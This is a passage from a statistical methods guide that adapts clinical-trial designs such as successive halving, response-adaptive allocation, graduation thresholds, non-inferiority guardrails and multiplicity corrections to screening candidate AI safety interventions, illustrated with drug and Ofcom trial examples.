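With 32 candidates, it takes five rounds to get down to one, so each round gets 3,200 of the 16,000 answers. The last column of the table assumes that one candidate lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 25%, that the other 31 do nothing, and that each ranking uses only the answers from that round.

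| Round | Candidates | Prompts per candidate | Standard error of one score | Chance that the good candidate survives the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 4.6 points | 87% |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3.2 points | 94% |
| 3 | 8 | 400 | 2.3 points | 98% |
| 4 | 4 | 800 | 1.6 points | over 99% |
| 5 | 2 | 1,600 | 1.1 points | over 99% |

Under halving, the good candidate comes first about 80% of the time, compared with about 64% under equal allocation with 500 prompts per candidate. About two thirds of the failures under halving happen in the first round, when each score is based on only 100 prompts, so a cautious team might use more prompts in that round or drop fewer candidates.

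The advantage is much smaller if the team wants several graduates. Stopping after round 3 uses 9,600 answers and leaves four candidates, which include the good one 80% of the time. If the team instead spread the 9,600 answers equally and took the top four, those four would include the good candidate 76% of the time.

Unlike a MAMS design, successive halving uses a fixed budget. But it ranks the candidates against each other, so it produces a winner even if all 32 are useless. The team still needs to compare the winner with the control to find out whether it works.

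Training recipes need an extra step because of seed noise. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error in the last round is 3.2 points instead of 1.1. The team can retrain the surviving recipes with a new seed in each round and rank them by their average score over all rounds so far. This takes 62 training runs and gives the two finalists five seeds each.

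### Response-adaptive allocation

Response-adaptive allocation changes each candidate's share of the prompts as results come in. The oldest version, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes it as giving each arm a share of new patients proportional to the probability that it is the best arm, given the results so far.

To find these probabilities, the team represents its uncertainty about each candidate's true failure rate as a probability distribution. It then draws one value at random from each distribution, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often each candidate's value is the lowest. Suppose three candidates have each answered 50 prompts and given 10, 13 and 16 harmful answers. If the team initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, the candidates' probabilities of being best are roughly 72%, 22% and 6%, and they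 get those shares of the next batch.

Practical versions usually limit how far the shares can move. *Effects of Allocation Method and Time Trends* tested a version that always gives the control one third of new patients and divides the rest among the treatment arms in proportion to each arm's probability of being best. An arm with a probability below 12.5% gets no patients until the next look. The study compared this rule with fixed allocation and with two ways of dropping arms, using simulated trials with four treatments, a control and 240 patients.

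The adaptive rule and a simpler rule, which permanently drops any arm with less than a 10% chance of being best, performed about equally well and better than the others overall. Dropping arms based on their p-values against the control, as a MAMS design does, was moderately worse. Fixed allocation was worst on every measure, including power and the chance of selecting the best treatment. When the four treatments had graded benefits, the two leading rules assigned more than 90 patients to the treatment eventually selected, compared with 40 under fixed allocation.

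These results apply to a search for the single best arm. A team that plans to promote several candidates has a goal closer to finding every treatment that works, and the study cites earlier work in which dropping arms based on p-values performed adequately for that goal.

### Why the control must be measured at the same time

During a screen, a provider may update the judge model or the model under test, or a colleague may rewrite some of the prompts. If the team measured the control before such a change and a candidate after it, the candidate's measured gain includes the effect of the change.

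Adaptive allocation can produce this error even when the control runs throughout. Suppose a useless candidate and the control have each answered 50 prompts, and both have a true failure rate of 30%. The candidate happens to be ahead, so it gets 75 of the next 100 prompts and the control gets 25. Before those 100 answers are scored, an update makes the judge more lenient, and the measured failure rate of both falls to 20%. On average, the candidate's overall rate is then 24.0% and the control's is 26.7%. The candidate appears 2.7 points better only because a larger share of its answers were scored after the update.

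In the simulations above, a steady improvement in all patients' outcomes raised the type I error rate of the adaptive designs from 2.5% to between 5% and 6%. The rate stayed close to 2.5% in designs that kept a constant ratio of control patients to patients in each remaining arm, and in adaptive designs when the analysis included the time period as a variable. Adjusting for the time period typically lowered power by 1 to 5 percentage points when there was no trend, but the study recommends the adjustment whenever feasible.

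When the success rate changes during a trial, more aggressive allocation rules can produce more false positives. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a two-arm trial with 100 patients and equally good treatments. A 24-percentage-point rise in the success rate during the trial increased one bandit-based rule's false positive rate from 5% to almost 25%. The rate stayed just above 5% for a rule that aims for a more moderate split.

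Correcting for time works only if the change affects every arm equally. If the new judge is better at recognising one candidate's style of refusal, that candidate's score will shift relative to the others, and adjusting for time cannot separate this shift from a real difference.

The safest approach is to run the control in every round, on the same prompts and in the same batch as the candidates, and to compare scores within rounds. Similarly, when STAMPEDE adds a treatment, it compares that treatment only with control patients who joined during the same period. Successive halving is robust to changes between rounds if each ranking uses only that round's answers, because a change that affects every candidate equally can't alter the order. Unlike trial teams, AI teams can also save every answer and regrade them all at the end with one version of the judge. Regrading doesn't help if the model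 under test has changed, so the team should use a fixed version of that model where possible.

### The dispute over adaptive allocation

Most arguments over adaptive allocation concern two-arm trials. Supporters say that it gives more patients the better treatment, while critics say that it loses power and is vulnerable to drift. *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses* reports a simulated trial of 150 patients, with success rates of 30% and 70%, in which equal allocation had 99% power and a bandit-based rule had about 80%.

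Adaptive allocation can also favour the wrong arm. Robertson and colleagues simulated 200-patient trials of two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. Under Thompson sampling, the worse treatment had a 14% chance of getting at least 20 more patients than the better one. The chance was about 7% when patients were assigned by coin toss, and 1% or less under several other adaptive rules.

The choice of rule also matters in *A historical note* (2026). The paper publishes a reply by Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues to a 2011 paper by Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, which had simulated a single adaptive procedure and found little or no benefit. The reply shows that, in one of the same scenarios, a different procedure needs 210 patients for 80% power, compared with 219 for equal allocation, and reduces the expected number of treatment failures from 159 to 150. This answers the claim that adaptive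 allocation has to reduce power, but the improvement is small.

The argument about patients doesn't apply to a safety team, since testing a model on more prompts than necessary does no harm. Adaptive allocation is therefore useful to the team only if it finds good candidates more efficiently. The evidence that it does is more favourable with many arms than with two, but still mixed. Robertson and colleagues cite two studies in which Bayesian adaptive allocation had more power than MAMS designs when only one treatment worked. They also cite a study of five-arm trials in which common adaptive methods were much less likely than equal allocation to select superior treatments, though they note that this study tested variants of only one procedure.

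Concentrating on the leader also leaves the team knowing less about the second-best candidate. The team may need that information if attackers find a way around the leader or it fails on a guardrail measure. In the simulations, simply dropping candidates by their probability of being best did as well as continuous reallocation, so a team has little reason to use the more complicated method. Dropping weak candidates and dividing the budget equally among the rest gets most of the benefit and is easier to protect from drift.

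### Halving followed by a validation test

*Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design under Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) combines successive halving with a separate test of the winner. Its examples come from online shopping, where a company might have hundreds of page designs to try. In the exploration phase, a halving algorithm selects one design within a fixed budget. In the validation phase, the company splits new visitors equally between the selected design and the current one, and the selected design has to beat the current one on every metric.

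The exploration phase is meant to find the candidate most likely to pass validation, which may not be the one with the highest score. For each metric, the algorithm divides the candidate's observed gain over the control by a measure of the noise, then adjusts for how strict the validation test is on that metric. It ranks the candidates by their weakest metric and drops the bottom half.

An example in the paper shows why the weakest metric matters. Candidate A modestly improves both of two metrics and has a 44% chance of passing on each, or 19% on both. Candidate B greatly improves the second metric and has a 99% chance of passing on it. It slightly worsens the first, but that metric is so noisy that B still has a 30% chance of passing. A team that maximised the chance of passing both tests would choose B, even though it is worse than the control on one metric. Judging by the weakest metric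 selects A. The same problem could arise in a safety screen with a noisy measure of needless refusals.

The algorithm also sets how often to sample the control. When all variances are equal, the control gets √k times as many answers as each candidate, where k is the number of candidates left in that round. With 32 candidates at the start, the control would get 5.7 times as many answers as each candidate in the first round and 1.4 times as many in the last.

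In simulations with 128 candidates and three metrics, only one candidate beat the control on all three. The method found this candidate more often than three alternatives did, and the candidate it chose was more likely to pass validation. In a separate one-metric test, the method's choices passed validation more than 80% of the time even when the candidates differed greatly in noise. Two older versions of halving, which rank candidates by average score, did much worse as those differences grew.

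When no candidate beat the control on every metric, the new method had a slightly higher false positive rate than the alternatives. It was better at finding near misses, which are harder for the validation test to reject than obviously bad candidates. The validation test's threshold provides most of the protection against false positives, so a better search doesn't justify relaxing it.

The theory assumes known variances and independent metrics. The first assumption matters little, since a version that estimated the variances performed almost as well, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome follows directly from its rate. The second is often false in online shopping, where revenue and profit come from the same customers. In *Adaptive Multi-Objective Optimization for Primary and Guardrail Criteria*, Mason and McQueen extend the method to correlated metrics and prove a limit on the probability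 of choosing the wrong candidate, but they report no experiments. Safety teams usually measure harmful answers and needless refusals on different prompts, so the sampling errors are largely independent. Seed noise is not independent, because a seed that makes a model refuse more often will affect both measures.

### An adaptive trial of tools against false posts

*Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), by the UK's communications regulator Ofcom, describes a real experiment with the same two phases. Ofcom wanted to know which tools help people recognise false posts on social media. In March 2025, it showed 6,000 adults a simulated feed of 10 true and five false posts. Participants said whether they thought each post was true and how confident they were, and Ofcom combined these answers into an accuracy score from 0 to 100.

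The trial had 12 arms. One was a control with no help, and the other 11 used these tools alone or in combination: a short educational quiz before the feed, a reminder halfway through, and three kinds of label on false posts, attributed to fact-checkers, AI or other users.

The first four rounds had 1,050 participants each. Ofcom divided the first round equally among the arms, then used exploration sampling, a variant of Thompson sampling designed to identify the best arm. If an arm has probability p of being best, its share of the next round is proportional to p(1 − p) instead of p, so no arm can get more than half. Ofcom also set a minimum share of 2%. After the fourth round, the two leading arms had 50% and 29% probabilities of being best. In another adaptive round, Thompson sampling would have given them those shares, and exploration sampling about 38% and 31%.

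The winning arm combined the quiz, the reminder and the fact-checker label. In the fifth round, Ofcom divided 1,800 new participants equally between this arm and the control. The winning arm raised the accuracy score by 4.9 points from 65.5, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 5.7. Its measured advantage in the first four rounds had been 5.2 points, so any winner's curse was small.

Adaptive allocation made the comparison between the top two arms more precise but the winner's comparison with the control less precise. By the end of round 4, the winner had 980 participants, the runner-up had 632, and the control, which the algorithm treated like any other arm, had only 141. The standard error was 0.44 points for the difference between the top two arms and 0.77 for the winner's gain over the control. Equal allocation would have given about 0.65 for both. Giving the control √11 times as many participants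 as each tool would have lowered the standard error of the winner's gain to about 0.58. The fifth round made up for the small control arm, with a standard error of 0.42, but only for the winner.

The trial provides less evidence about the other arms. The quiz alone had 228 participants and scored 0.8 points below the winning combination, with a standard error of about 0.6. Ofcom concludes that combinations of tools worked best, but this comparison can't rule out that the quiz alone works as well as the winner. That would matter to a platform, since a quiz doesn't require anyone to check posts.

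The average also combines very different effects on true and false posts. In the fifth round, the winning combination raised accuracy by 13.8 points on false posts but only 0.4 on true ones, and it significantly lowered accuracy on some true posts. Ofcom ran the rounds at the same time on consecutive days, which limited drift. But every round used the same 15 posts, so the fifth round tested the combination on new people and could not show whether it would work as well on other posts.

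## Setting the rule for graduation

After dropping the weak candidates, the team must decide which of the rest go on to the confirmatory test. It can take the K candidates with the best scores, however good or bad those scores are. It can take every candidate whose gain over the control passes a significance threshold. Or it can estimate each candidate's chance of passing the confirmatory test and take those above a cut-off such as 70%.

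Taking the top K fixes the number of candidates to confirm in advance, and it can work very well when most candidates are good. *Seamless phase II/III clinical trials using early outcomes* (Friede, Stallard and Parsons, 2019) simulated a trial of four doses of a drug for chronic lung disease. Always taking the two best doses into the second stage gave 86.6% power. A threshold that let through two doses on average gave between 65% and 79%, because it sometimes let through none. But every dose in the simulation worked, which favours the top-K rule.

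A team can also combine the two rules, graduating at most K arms and only those whose gain exceeds a threshold. In *A model-based approach for simulating adaptive clinical studies with surrogate endpoints*, Chen, Hartford and Zhao (2020) describe a version that takes only the best arm, so the trial may end with no graduate if that arm misses the threshold. With a larger K, the cap still protects the confirmation budget, and the threshold removes arms that rank in the top K but have too small a gain.

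### The predicted probability of success

A significance threshold is based on how surprising a candidate's score would be if the candidate were useless, while the predictive probability of success is how likely the candidate is to pass the next test. *Probability of Success under Population Shift for Phase III Trial Planning* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the chance of success averaged over the possible true effects, weighted by how likely each effect is given the earlier data.

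When the errors are normal, the average has a simple formula. Let d be the gain measured in screening, and let s1 and s2 be the standard errors of the screening and confirmatory stages. A candidate passes the confirmatory test if its measured gain there exceeds z × s2, where z is 1.96 for a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. If the team knew the true gain Δ, the chance of passing would be the ordinary power of the test,

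Φ((Δ − z × s2) / s2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The team doesn't know Δ. If it starts with a flat prior, which treats all true gains as equally plausible before screening, then after screening Δ has a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation s1. The confirmatory stage adds its own independent error, with standard deviation s2. The gain that the team will measure there is therefore normal with mean d and variance s1² + s2², and the chance that it exceeds z × s2 is

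Φ((d − z × s2) / √(s1² + s2²))

Suppose a recipe lowers the attack success rate by 8 points in screening. With 330 and 1,060 independent answers per model, the standard errors are roughly s1 = 3.4 and s2 = 1.9. The recipe needs a measured gain of 1.96 × 1.9 = 3.7 points to pass. The numerator is 4.3 and the denominator is 3.9, so the predictive probability is about 86%. Assuming that the true gain is exactly 8 points would give 99%.

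*Tolerance and Prediction Intervals for Non-normal Models* (2020) argues that "probability of success" is a misnomer if probability means long-run frequency, because the true effect is a fixed number and the actual chance of success is the power at that number. It suggests that inference on the power may suit the decision better. In the example, the 95% interval for the true gain runs from 1.3 to 14.7 points, and the power is 10% at the lower limit and nearly 100% at the upper limit. Reporting only the 86% probability of success hides this range of power, so it is worth reporting both.

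The predictive probability is also easy to confuse with the probability that a candidate is better than the control. With a flat prior, the recipe above has a 99% probability of being better. Given the same standard errors, a recipe with an 85% probability of being better would have a gain of 3.5 points and only a 48% chance of passing the confirmatory test. I-SPY 2 and the ProBio trial, described below, both have an "85% rule", but I-SPY 2 applies it to the predictive probability and ProBio applies it to the probability of being better than the control.

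Software for interim looks can also mislead a team that plans to confirm on new evidence alone, because it may count the screening data towards the final result. *An introduction to the determination of the probability of a successful trial* (2021) gives formulas for a partly complete trial whose final analysis includes the data already collected, and *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a shortcut for the same case that needs only the current p-value and the fraction of the data collected so far. If the final test in the example pooled both stages, the predictive probability would be about 95%, because the good screening result would count towards the pass. A team that plans to confirm on new evidence alone should use the lower figure.

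Where no formula fits, the team can simulate the rest of the trial. *Simulation‐Based Bayesian Predictive Probability of Success for Interim Monitoring of Clinical Trials* (Micoli, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from I-SPY COVID, a platform trial of treatments for severe COVID-19. With 58 patients on the drug cyclosporine and 75 on the control, the probability that cyclosporine sped up recovery was 44%, below the 97.5% needed to graduate. The researchers drew a possible true effect from its distribution given the data, simulated the remaining patients' outcomes, and applied the final test. They repeated this 2,500 times, and 6.1% of the simulated trials succeeded. The trial's monitoring committee recommended assigning no more patients to cyclosporine.

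### How the prior can decide graduation

A flat prior treats a true gain of 30 points as no less plausible than a gain of 1 point. Most safety teams know better than that. Suppose a team's earlier recipes had true gains scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. Using this as the prior pulls the estimate towards zero, by a factor of

4² / (4² + 3.4²) = 0.58

With the sceptical prior, the 8-point gain becomes 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Using these values for d and s1 lowers the predictive probability from 86% to about 61%. *Implementation and pratical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (2022) gives an example rule in which a drug goes to phase 3 if its predicted chance of success exceeds 70%. Under that rule, this recipe would graduate with the flat prior but not with the sceptical one, on the same data.

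The sceptical figure is probably closer to the truth when few candidates work. Suppose 4 of 40 candidates have a true gain of 8 points and the rest have none. Of the candidates that score 8 points in screening, about 64% would pass confirmation. Of those that score 3.7 points, only about 11% would pass, whereas the flat prior predicts half.

The prior also changes how the team treats noisy candidates. Suppose recipe A gains 4 points with a standard error of 2, and recipe B gains 10 points with a standard error of 5. Both gains are two standard errors above zero, so a significance threshold can't separate them. With a flat prior, A has a 54% chance of confirmation and B has 88%, which rewards B for being measured less precisely. The sceptical prior narrows the gap, giving A 42% and B 52%.

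A team can estimate the prior from its own screens. The variance of the measured gains is the variance of the true gains plus the variance of the noise. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 5.25 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.4, the true gains have a standard deviation of about 4. The team should fix the prior before it sees which candidates are near the cut-off.

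Drug developers often use a simpler discount. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* (Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of shrinking the phase 2 estimate to correct for the winner's curse. One method multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor before using it to choose the size of phase 3. Across the paper's cancer scenarios, the factor that gave the highest expected profit was between 0.65 and 0.80. These factors depend on assumed costs and profits, so a safety team shouldn't copy them, but some discount raised expected profit in every scenario.

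### When no candidate works

The table compares the rules for 40 candidates, using the standard errors above. It assumes that errors are independent and that any candidate that works has a true gain of 8 points.

| Rule | Useless graduates if none of the 40 works | Chance of no graduates if none works | Real graduates if 4 work | Useless graduates if 4 work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four | 4.0 | 0% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
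| One-sided significance at 10% | 4.0 | 1.5% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Predictive probability of 70%, flat prior | 1.8 | 16% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Predictive probability of 70%, sceptical prior | 0.1 | 88% | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The top-four rule looks good when exactly four candidates work, but the team can't know that number beforehand. If none works, the rule still produces four graduates, just as successive halving always produces a winner. Under the two threshold rules, the number of graduates at least depends on the evidence. If only one or two of 40 candidates pass at a 10% threshold, that suggests perhaps none of them works.

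When every candidate has the same standard error, each predictive rule is equivalent to a significance threshold. A 70% predictive probability corresponds to a gain of 5.8 points with the flat prior and 9.3 points with the sceptical one, or one-sided significance levels of 4.5% and 0.3%. *Decision rules for identifying combination therapies in open‐entry, randomized controlled platform trials* (Meyer, Mesenbrink and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that rules based on posterior probabilities, predictive probabilities and p-values can all translate into the same cut-off on the observed result. A predictive rule therefore doesn't control false graduations by itself, and the team has to work out the error rate that its cut-off implies.

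A strict screen can keep the rate of false graduations low. In the simulations in *A Seamless Phase II/III Design with Dose Optimization for Oncology Drug Development* (2024), only 2.19% of programmes entered phase 3 when none of the three doses worked.

### A prediction about one particular test

*Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026), a framework for early cancer trials, stresses that a predictive probability refers to one specified future study, with its own success criteria and assumptions about what carries over. The probability doesn't measure whether a treatment is promising in general. If a safety team doubles its confirmatory set or changes the mix of attacks, it has to recalculate the probability.

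He and colleagues give an example from lupus, an autoimmune disease. In a phase 2 trial of the drug anifrolumab, 62.6% of patients on the drug responded after a year, compared with 40.2% on placebo. The standard calculation gave phase 3 a 92% chance of success, but in that trial 36.1% of patients responded on the drug and 40.2% on placebo. The two trials had enrolled different populations. White patients, for example, made up 38% of the phase 2 trial and 72% of the phase 3 trial. When they reweighted the phase 2 data to match the phase 3 population, the predicted chance of success fell to 43%.

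This is weak evidence that the adjustment would have warned anyone, because He and colleagues made it after the trial had failed and had to reconstruct the phase 2 patients from published summaries. Their simulations support the method better, but matching barely helped when the populations differed in ways that the matched averages and variances didn't capture.

An AI team can easily make the same adjustment because it has every answer from the screen. Suppose half of the screening prompts are single messages and half are longer conversations. The recipe gains 14 points on the single messages and 2 on the conversations, for an average of 8. If 80% of the confirmatory set consists of conversations, the expected gain there is 4.4 points. Even with a flat prior, the predictive probability drops from 86% to about 56%.

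### Multiplying the error rates of the two stages

*The ProBio trial* (Crippa, De Laere and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform trial that matches prostate cancer treatments to genetic changes in the tumour. A treatment graduates for a group of patients when it has more than an 85% probability of delaying the cancer's progression for longer than the control. It leaves the trial if that probability falls below 15%. Treatments that graduate go on to a confirmatory trial with fixed randomisation.

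The researchers chose these thresholds by simulation. If no treatment works, the chance that at least one graduates is below 30%, with about 10% for each individual drug. They then give an example of a confirmatory test with a 15% error rate, which would bring the overall error to

30% × 15% = 4.5%

Two lenient tests can therefore be about as strict together as a single test at the usual 5% level. The multiplication is valid only if the errors of the two stages are independent, so that a useless treatment that graduates still has a 15% chance of passing the second test. To keep the errors independent, ProBio compares each graduate only with control patients from the confirmatory trial. If it reused the screening controls, and those patients had done badly by chance, a useless treatment would look better than it is at both stages.

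Errors in the screen and the confirmatory test may not be independent even if the two stages use different prompts. Suppose a judge mistakes a recipe's style for refusal, which gives a useless recipe an apparent gain of 5 points in both stages. With the standard errors from the example, the recipe has a 57% chance of passing a screen with a nominal 10% error rate, and then a 75% chance of passing a confirmatory test with a nominal 2.5% error rate. It passes both 43% of the time, although the nominal rates multiply to 0.25%. New prompts help only with sampling errors, so the confirmatory stage also needs a different judge, or human grading of a sample. Training recipes need new seeds as well, because a model that scored well thanks to a lucky seed will keep that advantage on new prompts.

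Multiplying the overall error rates of the two stages also assumes that there is at most one false graduate. With three useless drugs and a 10% screening error for each, the chance of at least one graduate is 27%, and multiplying by 15% gives 4.1%. The true chance that at least one passes both stages is 4.4%, because several may graduate and each gets its own chance to pass the second stage. The difference is small in a trial of ProBio's size, but with 40 useless candidates the product would be 14.8% and the true figure about 45%. A team with many candidates should multiply the two error rates for each candidate and then combine the results across candidates.

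### Weighing missed candidates against wasted tests

If a confirmatory run costs C and confirming a working intervention is worth V, the team gains on average by graduating any candidate whose predictive probability exceeds C/V. A 70% cut-off therefore implies that a success is worth only about 1.4 times the cost of a confirmatory run. A safety team would usually value a success more than that. A strict cut-off makes more sense when the team can do only a few confirmatory runs, because testing one candidate then means leaving out another.

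This rule works only if the predictive probabilities are accurate, and the flat prior makes them too high. The table shows how different cut-offs perform under the flat prior when 4 of 40 candidates have a true gain of 8 points.

| Cut-off | Gain needed in screening | Real graduates | Useless graduates | Extra confirmatory runs per extra real graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7.8 points | 2.1 | 0.4 | – |
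| 70% | 5.8 points | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 3.7 points | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 1.7 points | 3.9 | 11.2 | 22.5 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. A team that considers one working intervention worth ten confirmatory runs would lower the cut-off to 50% but not to 30%. If none of the 40 candidates works, the 50% cut-off would still send 5.5 of them to confirmation on average, so the team also needs the capacity to test those.

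Erdmann and colleagues optimised a similar trade-off for drug companies. In their most pessimistic scenario for the drug's effect, they doubled the profits from medium and large benefits, the latter from $300 million to $600 million. The best cut-off for going to phase 3 loosened from an observed hazard ratio of 0.80 to 0.86, and the best size for phase 2 rose from 82 events to 193. When missing a success would be a large loss, it can therefore be better to use a larger screening trial as well as a more lenient cut-off.

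Some companies add a middle zone between passing and failing. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (2022) describes a cancer trial that could end in "go", "consider" or "no go". The chance of "go" or "consider" had to be 90% if the drug had the hoped-for effect, and the chance of "go" could be at most 20% if the effect was borderline. The middle zone made the trial considerably smaller. For a safety team, "consider" could mean retraining the recipe with a new seed and testing it on new prompts. This gives useless candidates another chance to pass, so the team has to include the retest when calculating the error rate.

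### Tuning the thresholds by simulation

These calculations assume normal, independent errors and a single look at the data. A real screen has several looks, groups of similar prompts, noise between seeds, and guardrails, and a simulation can include all of these. The team assigns each candidate a hypothetical true gain and generates screening scores with realistic noise. It applies the full graduation rule, then generates confirmatory results for the graduates. After a few thousand repeats, it counts how many useless candidates graduated, how many good ones the rule missed, and how many confirmatory runs were used. It can then change the thresholds and run the simulation again.

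One scenario must be that nothing works. ProBio's simulations ranged from no differences between treatments to treatments that delayed progression by 5 to 10 months. A safety team might also simulate a few large gains, many small ones, and a candidate that helps but fails a guardrail. A reasonable procedure is to find the thresholds that keep false graduations acceptably low when nothing works, then choose the one that finds the most good candidates in the other scenarios.

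Averaging the false positive rate over scenarios can hide a high rate in some of them. When Meyer and colleagues simulated platform trials with randomly drawn treatment effects, some trials contained only effective treatments, so a false positive was impossible. Including those trials lowers the average, so they report the rate both for all trials and for only those in which a false positive could have occurred. A team that simulates mostly optimistic scenarios would also get a misleadingly low average, and should separately report the rate for the scenario where no intervention works.

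The team can check its simulation against real data by entering dummy candidates into the screen. For training recipes, a dummy repeats the control's training with a new seed. If the control had no extra training, the dummy is a recipe with harmless data that should have no effect. For prompts and filters, the dummy can be the unchanged system, queried again. Any dummy that graduates is a false graduate, and if dummies graduate much more often than the simulation predicts, the noise is larger than the team assumed.

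### Guardrails as non-inferiority tests

Teams often check a guardrail measure by testing whether the loss is statistically significant, and treat a non-significant result as a pass. With little data, a recipe can easily pass despite causing a real loss. Suppose the control answers 90% of questions correctly and a recipe lowers true accuracy by 3 percentage points. If each model is tested on an independent sample of 200 questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the loss only 24% of the time.

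A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team sets a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and a candidate passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. At a one-sided 5% level, the upper limit of the 90% confidence interval for the loss must be below 3 points. A candidate that truly loses 3 points then has a 5% chance of passing.

The test needs much more data, because a harmless candidate has to show that it is harmless. For accuracy p, margin m and independent samples, the number of items needed per model is

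n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate and 0.842 to 80% power for a candidate with no loss. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.03, n is about 1,240. With only 200 items, a harmless candidate would pass just 26% of the time. Pairing can reduce the number considerably. If both models answer the same questions and differ in correctness on 6% of them, about 410 questions are enough. Neither number allows for noise between seeds.

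*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for deciding on product changes, which requires an improvement on at least one success metric and non-inferiority on every guardrail metric. The guardrail tests need no correction for multiple testing, because a change that harms one guardrail has to pass the test for that guardrail, and having to pass the others as well can only lower its chances.

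Power does need a correction, because a harmless candidate has to pass every test. If it faces ten independent guardrails, each with 80% power, it passes them all less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the allowed chance of missing a good change equally among the guardrails and the success test. For 80% power overall with two guardrails, each test needs about 93% power, which raises the number of items needed from 1,240 to about 1,980.

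The full Spotify rule also blocks a change if any metric is significantly worse, even if the loss is within its margin. On a very large set, a model could show a significant 1-point loss and still pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin. Whether to accept such a loss is a judgement about the product, but the team should know about it. Small losses can also add up if each new intervention becomes part of the control for the next. Five interventions could each pass and together lower the score by nearly 15 points, so the team should also compare each new version with the original model.

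Few teams can test 32 candidates on 1,240 guardrail items each. A team can reasonably use the screen to drop only candidates with a clear guardrail loss and leave the non-inferiority test to the confirmatory stage, as long as nobody reports the screening result as evidence of no harm. The predictive probability should then cover the guardrails too. If the recipe with an 86% chance of confirming its safety gain also has a 90% chance of passing each of two guardrails, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all three tests is about 70%.

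## Limiting errors across many candidates and repeated looks

A team that independently tests 20 useless candidates at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). Looking repeatedly at one test also raises the chance of a false positive. If the team checks a useless candidate at five evenly spaced points and passes it as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, that chance is about 14%. With 20 useless candidates, each checked this way, the chance of at least one false positive is about 95%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a team that keeps checking indefinitely is certain to reject the null hypothesis eventually, even if it is true.

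These problems arise when a good interim result can end the test, or when the team wants to say which of many candidates work.

### Correcting for many candidates

The table lists eight candidates, each compared with the same control, in order of one-sided p-value. Without correction, six pass at the 5% level.

| Candidate | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Passes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
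| A | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | all four methods |
| B | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | Holm, Dunnett, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| C | 0.0084 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | Dunnett, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| D | 0.026 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| E | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| F | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | none |
| G | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | none |
| H | 0.60 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | none |

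The Bonferroni method divides the error rate by the number of candidates, so each one needs a p-value of 0.05/8 = 0.00625 or less, and only A passes. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so the method keeps the FWER at or below 5% however the results are correlated.

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/8. If that candidate passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6, and so on until a candidate fails, at which point all the remaining candidates fail too. A and B pass here, and C just misses. The FWER is still at most 5%, because when the method reaches the first useless candidate, all the useless ones are still in the list, so the threshold is then at most 5% divided by the number of useless candidates. Holm's method never passes fewer candidates than Bonferroni.

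Dunnett's method uses the fact that every comparison shares a control. If the control does badly by chance, all the candidates look better together, so their errors overlap and the total chance of an error is smaller than Bonferroni allows for. Cui, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Principles of Conditionality and Layering of Error Rates*, give the correlation between two candidates' test statistics. When each candidate has n answers and the control has n₀, it is

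1 / (1 + n₀/n)

If the control and each candidate have the same number of answers, the correlation is 0.5, and Dunnett's method raises the threshold for eight candidates from Bonferroni's 0.00625 to about 0.0086, so C passes. If the control has 5.7 times as many answers as each candidate, the correlation is only 0.15 and Dunnett's method gains little over Bonferroni. The formula assumes independent answers, but candidates in an AI screen usually share prompts as well as a control, so a team may do better to estimate the correlations by resampling its data.

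The Benjamini–Hochberg method is guaranteed to control the FDR if the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation. It ranks the candidates from smallest p-value to largest and sets each candidate's threshold at its rank times 0.05/8. It then finds the candidate with the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and passes that candidate and every candidate with a smaller p-value. In the table that candidate is E, so D also passes, even though its p-value of 0.026 is above its threshold of 0.025.

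### False positives that arrive together

Sharing a control doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes that number less predictable. Cui and colleagues consider ten useless drugs, each tested at the 5% level, which gives an average of 0.5 false positives per trial. The standard deviation is 0.69 if the comparisons are independent and 1.16 if their correlation is 0.5. In the correlated case, most trials have no false positives and a few have several.

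If the control happens to score 1.5 standard errors worse than its true rate, and the control and the candidates have equal numbers of answers, every useless candidate has a 20% chance of passing a 5% test. In a screen of 32 useless candidates, about six would pass instead of one or two. If the control had 5.7 times as many answers as each candidate, the chance would be about 12%, which is a further reason to spend more of the budget on the control. A single control model trained with an unlucky seed has the same effect. If far more candidates pass than the team expected, it should retrain or remeasure the control before accepting the results.

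### Candidates that keep arriving

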